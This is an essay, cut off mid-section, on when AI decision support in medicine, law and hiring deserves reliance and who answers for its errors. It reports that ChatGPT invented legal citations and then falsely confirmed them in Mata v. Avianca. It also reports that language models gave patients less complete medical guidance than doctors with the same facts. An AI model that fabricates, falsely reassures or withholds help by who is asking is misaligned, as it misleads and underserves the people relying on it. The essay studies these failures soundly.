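# Epistemic trustworthiness and collective accountability in AI decision support for high-stakes settings

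## Decision support, trust and accountability: the basic ideas

A decision support system is software that gives a score, a prediction or a recommendation to a person who then makes the decision. Doctors use such systems to read scans, and child-welfare staff use them when deciding which reports of maltreatment to investigate. These are high-stakes settings, where a wrong decision can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, family or livelihood. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what conditions a system must meet before people can justifiably rely on it, and about who should be held accountable when its advice is wrong.

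Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, use an invented case, the "deferential radiologist", to raise the question of who should answer for a patient's death. A radiologist studies the patient's X-ray and suspects that a tumour is malignant. A diagnostic system with a better record than human readers classifies it as benign with high confidence. The radiologist has perhaps disagreed with the system several times before and turned out to be wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, treatment comes too late, and the patient dies. If the radiologist had not consulted the system, he would have acted on his own judgement, which was correct.

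Real AI systems can outperform doctors on average and still make errors that a competent doctor would not. Lang and colleagues cite a Google system for reading mammograms, reported in 2020, which achieved a 9.4% reduction in missed cancers and a 5.7% reduction in false alarms compared with US radiologists. In testing, however, the system missed some cancers that all six radiologists found.

### The people around the system

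In decision support, the human normally has the last word (Vereschak, Alizadeh et al., 2024, *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*). When the system's recommendation conflicts with the person's first opinion, the person has to choose between them. The choice is harder if the system, like the radiologist's, is a "black box", meaning that people can measure how often it is right but nobody, including its programmers, can explain how it reached a particular result.

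Vereschak and colleagues distinguish the practitioners who design and deploy a system from its users and from "decision subjects", the people the decision affects. In the radiologist's case, the radiologist is the user and the patient is the decision subject. The developer built the system, and the hospital is the deployer because it put the system to use. A regulator sets the conditions under which the hospital may deploy it.

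The patient, radiologist, hospital, developer and regulator are all exposed to the system's errors, but very unequally. The patient bears the physical harm and has the least say. She may never see the system's output, and her main protection is to change doctors if she dislikes how hers reaches decisions. The radiologist can err by following a bad recommendation or overriding a good one, and his professional standing depends on the outcome. The hospital risks repeating the same error, because a flaw in one product can affect every patient whose scan passes through it. The developer may learn of an error only if the hospital reports it, and the regulator often has to judge a product on evidence the developer supplied.

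These dependencies between people also shape attitudes to the software. Vereschak and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners and seven decision subjects, and found that other people influenced trust in a system more strongly than the system's own features did. The sample was small and recruited partly through the researchers' friends and colleagues, so the study cannot establish how common this is. But it suggests that patients who ask about a diagnostic system are often asking about the doctor and the hospital.

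### Reliance and trust

Philosophers use "trust" more narrowly than people do when they say a doctor "trusts" a system. To rely on a person or thing is to act on the expectation that it will perform, without assuming anything about its motives. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), held that trust also involves depending on another's good will. In her example, someone has poisoned the food on a shop's shelves. Customers with nowhere else to buy food may still rely on fear of the security guards to deter poisoners, even though they no longer trust their fellow shoppers.

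Failed trust also differs from failed reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have wronged them. Someone who trusts, by contrast, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

Later philosophers often shorten this to a contrast between betrayal and disappointment. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that the shorter version loses Baier's middle term. A climber who drops his partner's rope breaches her trust, but he betrays her only if he is also disloyal. The middle term is the useful one in medicine, because a patient whose radiologist was careless has a complaint that goes beyond disappointment, even if he was not disloyal to her.

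Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires good will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* describes the common view that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor" and reports several objections to Baier's proposal that the factor is good will. For instance, we seem to trust strangers without presuming that they wish us well, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Rival accounts identify the factor as the trusted person's interest in maintaining the relationship, or as a moral commitment. Most of these proposals concern motives, and a diagnostic system has no motives of the relevant sort.

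The philosopher Karen Jones argued in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). By agents she meant things with wills, including firms and government bodies. On her view, the patient can trust the hospital and the company that built the system as well as the doctor, and could also trust a future machine that had a will of its own.

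One might therefore hold a system to two standards. Moral trustworthiness requires a disposition to do the right thing for the right reasons, as well as reliability. Epistemic trustworthiness means being worth relying on as a source of information, which includes showing where that reliance should stop. The radiologist's system is not morally trustworthy, but it is harder to tell from the story whether it was epistemically trustworthy. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence, but even a system whose high-confidence answers are right 98 times in 100 gets two wrong, so we cannot tell from one death whether this system's high-confidence answers were usually right.

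### Responsibility and accountability

A person is responsible for something when it is fitting to praise her, blame her or expect her to put things right. Most accounts set at least two conditions. The knowledge condition requires her to know or believe some minimum of relevant facts about what she is doing, and the control condition requires her to have some minimum of influence over it. Failing to meet a condition does not excuse a person who is at fault for her own ignorance or inability, so a doctor who never read the instructions cannot plead ignorance of the system's limits. Philosophers have proposed further conditions, such as intention, but Lang and colleagues treat knowledge and control as jointly sufficient.

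The radiologist partly meets both conditions. He controlled the recommendation, and he knew that the system was right more often than he was. But he did not know that it was wrong this time, and he could not inspect its reasons to compare them with his own. Lang and colleagues conclude that he should not bear all the blame. The diagnosis came from a collaboration, and they find it strange to use that collaboration as the reason for holding the human partner responsible for everything.

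They accept that some ordinary responsibility stays with him, but they doubt that he failed in any duty by deferring, because he knew the system was more accurate and had no way to resolve the disagreement. This conclusion seems hasty. A biopsy would have resolved the disagreement, and the system's greater overall accuracy doesn't show that he was right to skip it. Suppose that when this radiologist suspects cancer and the system's result is benign, the system is right nine times in ten. Deferring every time spares nine patients a needless biopsy and leaves the tenth with an untreated cancer. A doctor could reasonably find that unacceptable, but might accept deferring if the system were right 999 times in 1,000. The radiologist needed an error rate for this particular kind of disagreement, but he had only a general record and his memory of a few earlier cases. The developer and the hospital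 were far better placed to produce that number.

Accountability can exist without blame. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European governance, defined it as a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a professional association or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

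Bovens included consequences because without them the actor is only handing over information. The consequences need not be legal penalties or come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave others to act on it. Transparency is not enough for accountability, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine what the actor has disclosed. A developer that posts its error rates on a website becomes accountable when someone with standing can challenge the figures and the developer may face consequences based on its answers.

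The same test applies to an apology. Lang and colleagues imagine the radiologist telling the patient that he did not recommend a biopsy because he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, and that he is sorry he failed in his duty as her doctor. He thereby takes responsibility and begins to give an account. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires that the patient or her family can question him and that a body such as a licensing board can act on what he says.

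*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), a paper on explainability in AI, argues that the ability to explain decisions is what finally matters, and that people should avoid uses of AI that reduce them to checking outputs. It still allows opaque systems a supporting role, even in high-risk decisions. By the standard of explainability, "the system is usually right" is a thin explanation of why this patient had no biopsy, although it may be the only honest one the radiologist can give.

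Responsibility can exist without accountability, and vice versa. A doctor who ignores a warning may be fully to blame even if nobody ever asks him about it. A company may have to explain, and pay for, an error that no one could have foreseen. The distinction is also partly a feature of English. Bovens notes that French, German and Dutch, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability".

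### Where the dispute began

Researchers were already studying trust in automation in the 1980s. An influential definition from that tradition, by John Lee and Katrina See, treats trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Vereschak and colleagues build on this definition, which does not refer to the agent's motives. The radiologist trusted the system by Lee and See's definition but only relied on it by Baier's. Some of the later disagreement arises because writers use "trust" for both ideas.

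The word then entered policy. On 8 April 2019 an expert group presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), after a consultation on an earlier draft drew more than 500 comments. Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Lawfulness and robustness can be required of any engineered object, such as a bridge. The ethical requirement, respect for "ethical principles and values", is more ambiguous, since it could apply to the people who build and use a system or to the system itself. Some philosophers have since argued that machines should aim to be reliable and that calling them trustworthy is a mistake, while others defend a richer notion of trust in AI.

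### The main argument

One response to the radiologist's case is to seek collective accountability, in which a team, an organisation or a chain of organisations is accountable, with defined parts for its members. The argument for it has four premises.

1. A decision support system cannot answer for a decision.
2. No single person has enough knowledge and control to answer for all of it.
3. The people and organisations around the system must therefore share accountability for the decision.
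4. Sharing accountability requires that each party know how reliable the system is.

Premise 1 uses "answer for" in Bovens's sense. Some systems can generate a fluent explanation of their output, but a fine or the loss of a licence cannot punish them, and they cannot owe a patient's family anything. Cases like the radiologist's support premise 2. The premise looks weaker for a doctor in sole practice who chooses, tests and uses a system herself, though even she would know little about how the developer trained it.

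The step to premise 3 depends on the unstated assumption that somebody ought to answer for the death. Lang and colleagues accept this assumption, but they also cite a contrary argument, made about military AI, that people can tolerate a responsibility gap (a harm for which nobody meets the conditions of responsibility) if the technology's benefits are great enough.

In premise 4, reliability means consistent competence, that is, success at the task in actual cases and in relevantly similar possible ones. Sharing accountability requires everyone involved to know how reliable the system is. A compensation fund could divide the cost of errors among developers and hospitals without telling radiologists how often the system fails, but payment is only one of the consequences an actor may face. A radiologist would still be unable to explain to the family why he had thought it reasonable to act on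 the system's result.

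## What makes a system worth relying on

If a clock has stopped at three and someone glances at it at exactly three o'clock, she forms a true belief, but only by luck, because the same glance ten minutes later would have misled her. In a 1976 paper on perceptual knowledge, the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that such beliefs fall short of knowledge because knowledge has to come from a reliable process. A reliable process produces true beliefs in actual situations, and it would also produce true beliefs, or at least avoid false ones, in relevant situations that did not arise. Reading a stopped clock does not meet this second requirement, which is called the counterfactual clause.

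In Goldman's best-known example, a driver sees a barn and takes it for one. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look the same from the road. His eyesight is good and his belief is true, but he would have believed the same thing in front of a fake, so he does not know he is looking at a barn. The fakes are a relevant possibility because he could easily have stopped at one. For a system that reads X-rays, the relevant possibilities would include next week's patients and the same patient X-rayed on a different machine, but not every image someone could construct to fool it.

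### Reliability without seeing inside

Goldman's process reliabilism appeals to philosophers of computing because it does not require anyone to follow the process step by step, which nobody can do with a black box. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process "essentially" opaque because human limits prevent people from knowing everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified.

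Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, address the sceptical worry that if people had to check every step before they could justifiably believe a computer simulation's results, they could hardly ever believe them. Their answer, "computational reliabilism", is that a person's belief in a result is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. They use Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes a good one tomorrow more likely, whereas a good espresso that a bad machine makes by luck does not.

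Goldman's theory allows a belief to be justified even if the believer has no idea that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that researchers who call a simulation reliable must be able to give reasons, and they name four sources for these:

- verification and validation, which check that the software correctly implements its mathematical model and that its results match the world
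- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- expert knowledge

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak reason to rely on a system on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They consider validation and verification stronger reasons. These tests must themselves be shown to be reliable, which starts a regress, and Durán and Formanek concede that they cannot say where it ends. For a diagnostic system, the regress would usually end at something like a biopsy, which doctors already accept on other grounds.

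They wrote about simulation, but others soon applied the idea to AI. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes how Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma used the same four sources to defend trust in opaque medical systems. *From understanding to justifying* applies the theory to forensic evidence and points out that it allows occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall.

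Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that computational reliabilism sets no threshold for how many errors are acceptable. The bare minimum would be more true beliefs than false ones, but a system that was right 51% of the time would meet it and still be useless for deciding who needs a biopsy. Schmidt and Blatt argue that the threshold should depend on the moral stakes, and that assessors should treat false alarms and missed cases separately. This seems right, but it means that "reliable" is partly an ethical judgement, so two hospitals could agree on all of a system's test results and still disagree about whether it is reliable enough to use.

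### Right once and right every time

A good score on single attempts can hide inconsistency, which shows up only over repeated trials. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

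Much of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A system with an independent 97% chance of success on each of four attempts will get all four right only about 89% of the time. The lower score therefore shows what the higher score means for someone who relies on the system repeatedly, and it doesn't have to indicate a hidden defect.

The benchmark doesn't measure error rates in ordinary use, because each family started from a question that at least one model had already failed. It also can't show how well a specialised mammogram reader works. But its method is more widely useful, because asking close variants of a question is a practical test of Goldman's counterfactual clause. It checks whether a system that answered correctly would still have done so if the situation had been slightly different.

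Consistency is not enough to make a system worth relying on, because a system can be wrong every time. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on land changes seen from satellites, put 226 questions to each model three times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave both right and wrong answers on 13 questions and was wrong all three times on 20. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was more consistent, with mixed results on only 11 questions, but was wrong all three times on 31. A user who checked answers by running the question again might have caught the mixed results, but might well have taken repeated errors for confirmation.

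### The user is part of the process

Schmidt and Blatt's main objection to computational reliabilism is that software alone does not produce a person's belief, because the person also has to interpret the output. In their example, a police officer steers a rescue robot through a suspected bomb laboratory, and the display labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may conclude beyond any reasonable doubt that the object is a door, while someone who knows the limits of the recognition software will probably be more cautious. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable belief-forming process in one person and an unreliable one in another. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that a system is trustworthy only relative to particular users and uses.

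Schmidt and Blatt are right about beliefs, but their conclusion awkwardly implies that a diagnostic system would become less trustworthy if a hospital hired careless radiologists, even though the system itself had not changed. It helps to distinguish how often the computer is right from how often people who use it end up with true beliefs, as Schmidt and Blatt do in a footnote. If trained, attentive users keep misreading the display, the product is at fault, but if they never look at it, the hospital has a staffing problem. In both cases, testing only the software does not test the whole process that patients depend on.

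*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) examines a different attitude, the user's confidence in the system as a whole. Suppose a company supplies 100 hospitals with one copy each of a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each copy meets the designers' standard at first. Then patient populations and treatments change, and after two years any given copy has an 80% chance of still meeting the standard. A doctor's confidence that her copy meets the standard is "vindicated" if it equals this objective probability, so here she should be 80% confident.

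She could reach that figure by luck, like the person looking at the stopped clock, perhaps because the sales representative sounded fairly convincing. For Ferrario, her confidence is justified only if it comes from a reliable way of assessing the system, one that usually keeps the difference |*c* − *r*| within a small margin ε. A doctor who has compared months of predictions with later laboratory results might meet this condition.

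A doctor can be 80% confident that the program meets its standard without being 80% confident that this patient has sepsis. It is also hard to use *r* in practice, because nobody knows its value. Ferrario accepts that *r* is mainly useful in theory and suggests that researchers estimate it from a system's history of malfunctions and retraining. Doctors cannot run thousands of tests at the bedside, so Ferrario, like Schmidt and Blatt, expects them to depend heavily on certification by outside bodies.

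### What a good source of information provides

In *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* (2022), Ramón Alvarado argues that AI could deserve only epistemic trust, meaning trust that depends strictly on a source's capacity to provide information or convey knowledge. He reasons that developers design AI above all to extend what people can know, so people who trust it properly trust it in that role. Cano Abadía and Goisauf note in *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) that he leaves open whether AI deserves even this trust. A doctor could not use his argument to determine which systems have earned it.

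Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, offer a more detailed test. They write mainly about systems that generate text, but they include decision support when people treat its output as evidence or advice. On their definition, a system is epistemically trustworthy when it gives a particular user, in her situation, adequate grounds to rely on an output, verify it, contest it or withhold reliance. They presuppose accuracy and add three conditions:

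- Epistemic humility: the system communicates the limits of its competence in a form that users can act on, and continues to do so when they question it or ask for confirmation.
- Epistemic access: users can in practice inspect the basis of an output, question it and override it.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice: the system does not discount people's knowledge, or their need for guidance, because of who they are.

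The American court case *Mata v. Avianca* illustrates a failure of humility. Two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, with plausible names and quotations. When others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which said they did. In 2023 the court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm. Karnatak and colleagues fault the system separately for giving no warning with the original citations and for giving false reassurance later. A test of first answers alone would have missed the false reassurance. They add that neither failure relieved the lawyers of their duty to check.

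A system can be accurate without being humble. A scan reader might be right 95 times in 100 yet report 99.9% confidence in every result. Under computational reliabilism, believing its results seems justified, because 95% of those beliefs will be true. But a radiologist who reads the display may believe both that a tumour is benign and that this is practically certain. Only the first belief comes from a reliable process, and the second may cause the patient to miss her biopsy. Because the confidence score is the same for every result, it also can't help the radiologist find the five that need a second look. Karnatak and colleagues are right not to call such a system "trustworthy" for high-stakes decisions.

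Warnings help only if users understand them. Karnatak and colleagues describe a research assistant for policy professionals that declined to answer 40% to 70% of questions when its library held about 50 reports. Users took these refusals as a sign that the system was not much good. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports, refusals fell below 10%, and users began to see them as judgements about the evidence. The system had become both more useful and more selective in its refusals, so it is unclear how much each change affected users' interpretation.

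### Are all three conditions necessary?

Karnatak and colleagues argue that a high score on one condition cannot make up for failure on another. They show that a distinct defect remains whenever one condition is missing. For example, a system might admit its limits and treat its users fairly, yet give them no way to inspect or contest what it produces. Their analysis shows that the conditions guard against different defects, but not that every such defect makes reliance unreasonable.

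The condition of access is doubtful if it means access to a system's reasons. Someone using a home pregnancy test cannot inspect the chemistry, but she can reasonably rely on the result because other people have tested the product thoroughly, and she can challenge it with a blood test. If a developer cannot disclose how a system works, Karnatak and colleagues would accept other audit mechanisms, summaries of the evidence or routes for contesting results. So users may instead need access to evidence of how often the system errs and to a second opinion.

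Access to sources can be less valuable than it looks. Karnatak and colleagues cite a study of three legal research tools that link their answers to sources. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some citations were to real cases that did not support the claim, which a lawyer would have had to read the case to discover.

IatroBench, a test of medical advice from language models, suggests that resistance to epistemic injustice is distinct from accuracy. It presented identical clinical facts either as a patient's question or as a doctor's. Across five models, the doctor's version drew more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem was told to seek a referral. The patient may have received no false information, yet the model failed her as a source.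 The psychiatrist could still have had good grounds to rely on what he received. Resistance to epistemic injustice therefore seems necessary for a system to be worth relying on for the people it treats as lesser knowers, but a failure towards them does not automatically make everyone else's reliance unreasonable.

In *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare*, Akgün and Akgün (2026) propose conditions for justified trust in medical language models that give more weight to the setting than Karnatak and colleagues' framework does. Someone must be able to check the output against a known source, oversight must match the clinical risk, someone must have assessed the harm an error could do, and it matters whether a mistaken decision could be reversed. Only the first condition has a clear counterpart in Karnatak and colleagues' framework. In Akgün and Akgün's account, the importance of each condition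 also varies with the task, so the same program could be worth relying on for a referral letter, which a doctor can correct later, but not for an irreversible treatment.

### Good on average, poor for some patients

Suppose a system reads scans for 1,000 patients. It is right for 95% of the 900 in a majority group and 60% of the 100 in a minority group. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, which might meet a hospital's threshold even though the system is wrong for 40% of the minority patients.

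Whether a doctor's belief about that patient comes from a reliable process depends on how we describe the process. "Reading a scan" is 91.5% reliable, while "reading a scan from this group" is 60% reliable. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it affects every form of reliabilism. Goldman's counterfactual clause gives some guidance. If group membership affects the error rate, the patient should be compared with others in her group, since an average dominated by other patients is little evidence about her.

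Cano Abadía and Goisauf report an argument that radiology systems can wrong patients as knowers when imaging datasets under-represent people like them and clinicians habitually favour the algorithm's output over the patient's account. These two faults make each other worse, because the system is more often wrong about such patients and doctors are less likely to listen when they say something is wrong.

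Humility could fix part of this problem. If the system reliably flagged scans from the smaller group as outside its competence, a human would read them, and the hospital could rely on the system for the other 900 patients. The smaller group would still benefit less from the technology, which is a fairness concern, but the system would no longer mislead anyone about those patients.

This suggests a more exact definition of epistemic trustworthiness. A system is epistemically trustworthy for a particular use if it is reliable for the kinds of case and user involved, and if those users can tell where it stops being reliable. They might learn this from the system's output or from information the developer and deployer supply. The stopped clock fails because it is unreliable, even at three o'clock. The overconfident scan reader is fairly reliable, but its output doesn't show its limits, so it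 fails unless the hospital warns users about them. The system with the good average is trustworthy for the smaller group only if it discourages doctors from relying on it for that group.

### Opaque systems and chains of trust

The definition leaves out accountability, which many philosophers of science consider essential. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the fact that no member of a large team in modern science can check everything the others do. Scientists therefore have to trust one another to be honest and careful. Such trust makes sense only towards agents who can answer for their conduct. Peer review, training and record-keeping give it a rational basis.

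Traditionally, we have trusted instruments by trusting the people who make or understand them. When we cross a bridge, we trust its engineers, and a biologist who does not understand her microscope can trust someone who does. Koskinen argues that if an AI system is essentially opaque, nobody understands it well enough to take full, informed responsibility for how it works. Scientists who use it then depend on something that cannot be held to account, and they have no accountable expert to trust instead.

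Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque systems, but she objects that they account only for reliance and not for who takes responsibility. She also doubts that users can monitor such systems adequately. She cites an experiment in which researchers designed a small colourful patch that made image classifiers label the whole scene a toaster when it was placed there. A scientist will notice if a seagull is labelled a toaster, but may miss a subtler error.

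In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) accepts that science needs trust between accountable people but denies that opacity rules out such trust, because human minds are opaque too. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques she sees, describe her training and cite her excellent record, but she cannot guarantee that nothing else influenced her. If trust required knowing everything that shaped a judgement, nobody could trust any scientist.

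Peters thinks AI developers can offer similar reasons. They can use tools that estimate which features of an image most affected the output, then mask those features and see whether performance falls. He thinks scientists should trust developers whose models are accurate, independently verified, built with scientific experts, continuously monitored, and accompanied by sufficiently faithful explanations. He admits that current explanation methods may still need much improvement. He also treats trust as a matter of degree, so some remaining uncertainty reduces it without destroying it. He warns that Koskinen's position would let developers deny epistemic responsibility for their products by citing the models' opacity, even though developers choose the training data and the tests.

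The comparison with human minds defeats a demand for complete transparency, but Koskinen replies that scientists normally justify their claims with reasons others can examine independently, not with their private thought processes. A colleague can look at the plaques for herself. In a reply that Peters quotes, Koskinen denies that after-the-fact explanations of an AI system serve the same purpose. The disagreement is sharpest when a system detects a pattern that no human reader can recognise. A highlighted patch of the scan then gives the colleague nothing to assess medically, so she has only the system's record and the developer's tests to judge by.

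Those can still be good reasons to rely on the system, and Peters is right that developers can answer for them. A developer can explain which patients' scans it used for training, how it measured errors and what it did when performance fell. This restores much of Koskinen's chain, but still nobody can explain any individual result.

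## Why one accountable person is not enough

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses the example of a candle to explain how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operator learns what a device will do from its instructions, whether printed or common knowledge. This gives her control over the device, and by using it as specified she accepts responsibility for the results.

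Matthias argued that learning machines break this arrangement. His argument runs as follows.

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she has enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot fully predict or check its behaviour, because the machine acquires much of it from examples or from its own experience in use.
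3. The operator often cannot supervise the machine, because it has information she lacks or works too fast for her.
4. So nobody has enough control over some of the machine's behaviour, and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for it.

In support of premise 2, Matthias contrasted older software, in which a programmer can find and correct the faulty line, with neural networks, which store what they have learned in numerical weights that nobody can read. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error after installation, so they inevitably make errors. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the optimum, but could not have predicted this wait.

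Matthias's medical example fits the argument less well. A system looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias held that nobody could justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if the system's limits were known beforehand. But in that case the developers foresaw false alarms and chose to allow them, so others can ask them to defend that choice, even though the developers could not say which patients would suffer.

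Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge of this kind because it cannot rule out a particular error. That is a good reason not to blame the developers for one patient's result, but they can still be accountable for the error rate. Unlike the lift, a diagnostic system that stops learning before a hospital installs it also gives its developers a fixed product to test. The responsibility gap in decision support therefore seems narrower than Matthias suggested, covering individual errors that nobody could foresee but not the error rate.

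### The problem of many hands

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when no machine is involved. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. He rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole, and preferred to judge each official by what he or she personally caused and willed.

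Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without being liable for it. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Several programmers and executives had helped develop it, which obscured the key individuals' responsibility.

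Matthias's argument does not apply to the Therac-25, because the machine did not learn. The responsibility gap he describes could also arise for a lone inventor who built and ran a learning machine. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes a case that involves no machine and no ignorance. A committee of three will cut staff pay to fund safety measures only if a majority agrees on each of three issues. Each member votes no on a different issue, so each opposes the cut. Every issue still passes by two votes to one, so the cut goes ahead, and staff who feel wronged can find no member who wanted it.

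The remedies also differ. Good records of who did what make the problem of many hands easier to deal with, but no developer could have used them to predict which patient the system would misdiagnose.

In *Uncovering the gap*, Llorca Albareda (2025) argues that the responsibility gap is nevertheless not a separate problem. The argument depends on what sort of agent an AI system is, and Llorca Albareda sets out three possibilities in a 2024 extended abstract. If the system is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, it and the people around it may form a responsible collective agent. If it is a moral agent that cannot bear responsibility, or is not a moral agent at all, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands. Diagnostic systems cannot currently bear responsibility, so on this account their responsibility gap is a problem of many hands.

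This is useful advice about where to look. Llorca Albareda notes that AI adds new things for people to be responsible for, such as large databases and training criteria, which somebody chose. The idea is less convincing as a strict reduction because it does not account for the lone inventor. Investigators might also trace every contribution to a wrong diagnosis and find that everyone had taken reasonable care.

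### Those who deny the gap

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap, or that it does not matter. Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility involves several practices besides blame, and these can deal with some apparent gaps. For example, a hospital could explain why it bought a system even if nobody deserved blame for the system's error. Da Silva replies that meeting one demand of responsibility need not meet the others. An explanation, for instance, does not give a patient the redress she is owed.

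The distinction Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) draw between four gaps strengthens the reply. There may be nobody to blame, people may be less able to explain their conduct to one another, the public may be unable to obtain reasons for decisions, and people may not understand how their own actions relate to what the technology does. Da Silva notes that explainable AI might help the public obtain reasons while leaving nobody to blame.

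Peter Königs questions whether responsibility gaps, if they exist, are a real problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, class him as a "deflationist", someone who thinks existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty. A storm can destroy a house without anyone being to blame, and a deflationist could say the same of an unforeseeable misdiagnosis. But people chose to build and use the diagnostic system, so it seems reasonable for its victims to hold them accountable and expect answers from them, even if nobody is at fault.

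Other critics dispute the loss of control. In *The Control Paradox* (2020), Ezio Di Nucci points out that people often introduce technology to increase their control over a task. A hospital that misses fewer cancers after buying an AI system has more control over its results in that sense, although its doctors may have less control over any one diagnosis. In *Artificial agents* (2024), Veluwenkamp and Hindriks shift attention from responsibility gaps to "control gaps", where a machine is under less control than it should be.

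Kiener goes furthest, arguing in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. If so, the practical question is what each responsible person owes. Such an abundance would refute Matthias, but it would not show that one person can answer for everything.

### A person who receives reasons

Kevin Baum and colleagues (2022) make the best case for having one identifiable person who can bear the blame. In their example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, low because of her race and gender. Herbert, the manager who makes the final decision, rejects her. If others can fittingly blame Herbert, he has an incentive to decide carefully, and April can demand an admission and an apology from him.

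Baum and colleagues doubt that the developers can play this role. The developers may have been unable to foresee this particular output, and if they built the least biased system possible, they did nothing wrong. When several companies are involved, each can blame the others. Herbert, by contrast, saw the recommendation and could have refused it.

But he is to blame for discriminating only if he was in a position to know he was doing so. Suppose he ranked April among the top three candidates and the system did not. The system might be biased, or it might have detected a pattern he missed, for example that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. If he cannot tell which, Baum and colleagues argue, any choice between its judgment and his own would be arbitrary. Yet the system would be pointless if he could use its advice only when he already agreed with it.

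They conclude that the system should give reasons, showing which facts it counted for and against April, how much weight each had, and whether any fact cancelled another. Herbert could then check whether the system had a fact wrong or weighed the facts badly. If April's postcode and college had counted heavily, he would have grounds to suspect discrimination.

The charge of arbitrariness is too strong. A record of how often the system had been right in such disagreements could give Herbert a good reason to take one side, as it could have for the radiologist. But he could not tell from that record whether he was discriminating against April. The system's reasons would help him judge that.

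Current methods probably cannot supply an AI system's reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that a neural network may contain nothing like a chain of reasoning. They suggest building a simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs for similar cases and treating the information it relies on as the system's reasons. A method called LIME already approximates complex models in this way.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, objects that the outputs of explainable AI are not reasons on either of the main philosophical accounts. On the first, a person's reasons are the mental states or dispositions that cause her action, but it is unclear how anything inside a black box could amount to regarding a fact as favouring a decision. On the second, reasons show a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's own point of view, which presupposes recognisable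 beliefs and concerns that these models lack. Graff thinks it is better to treat the outputs as causal explanations, and warns that calling them reasons could lead users to rely on them too much.

Baum and colleagues use "reason" loosely, to mean any information that plays a certain role in producing the output, so they could accept much of this. Herbert might also need only a causal explanation. If he learned that April's postcode had lowered her rank, he could make the moral judgement himself. The more serious problem is that he sees an explanation of the simpler model and cannot check whether that model matches the original in April's case. He depends on the developer for that, so he cannot answer for the decision alone, even though he is the person who is supposed to.

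### When the system is usually better

The checker also has to be good enough to correct the system. Suppose a diagnostic system is right on 80% of a set of hard cases, and a generalist physician working without it is right on 40%.

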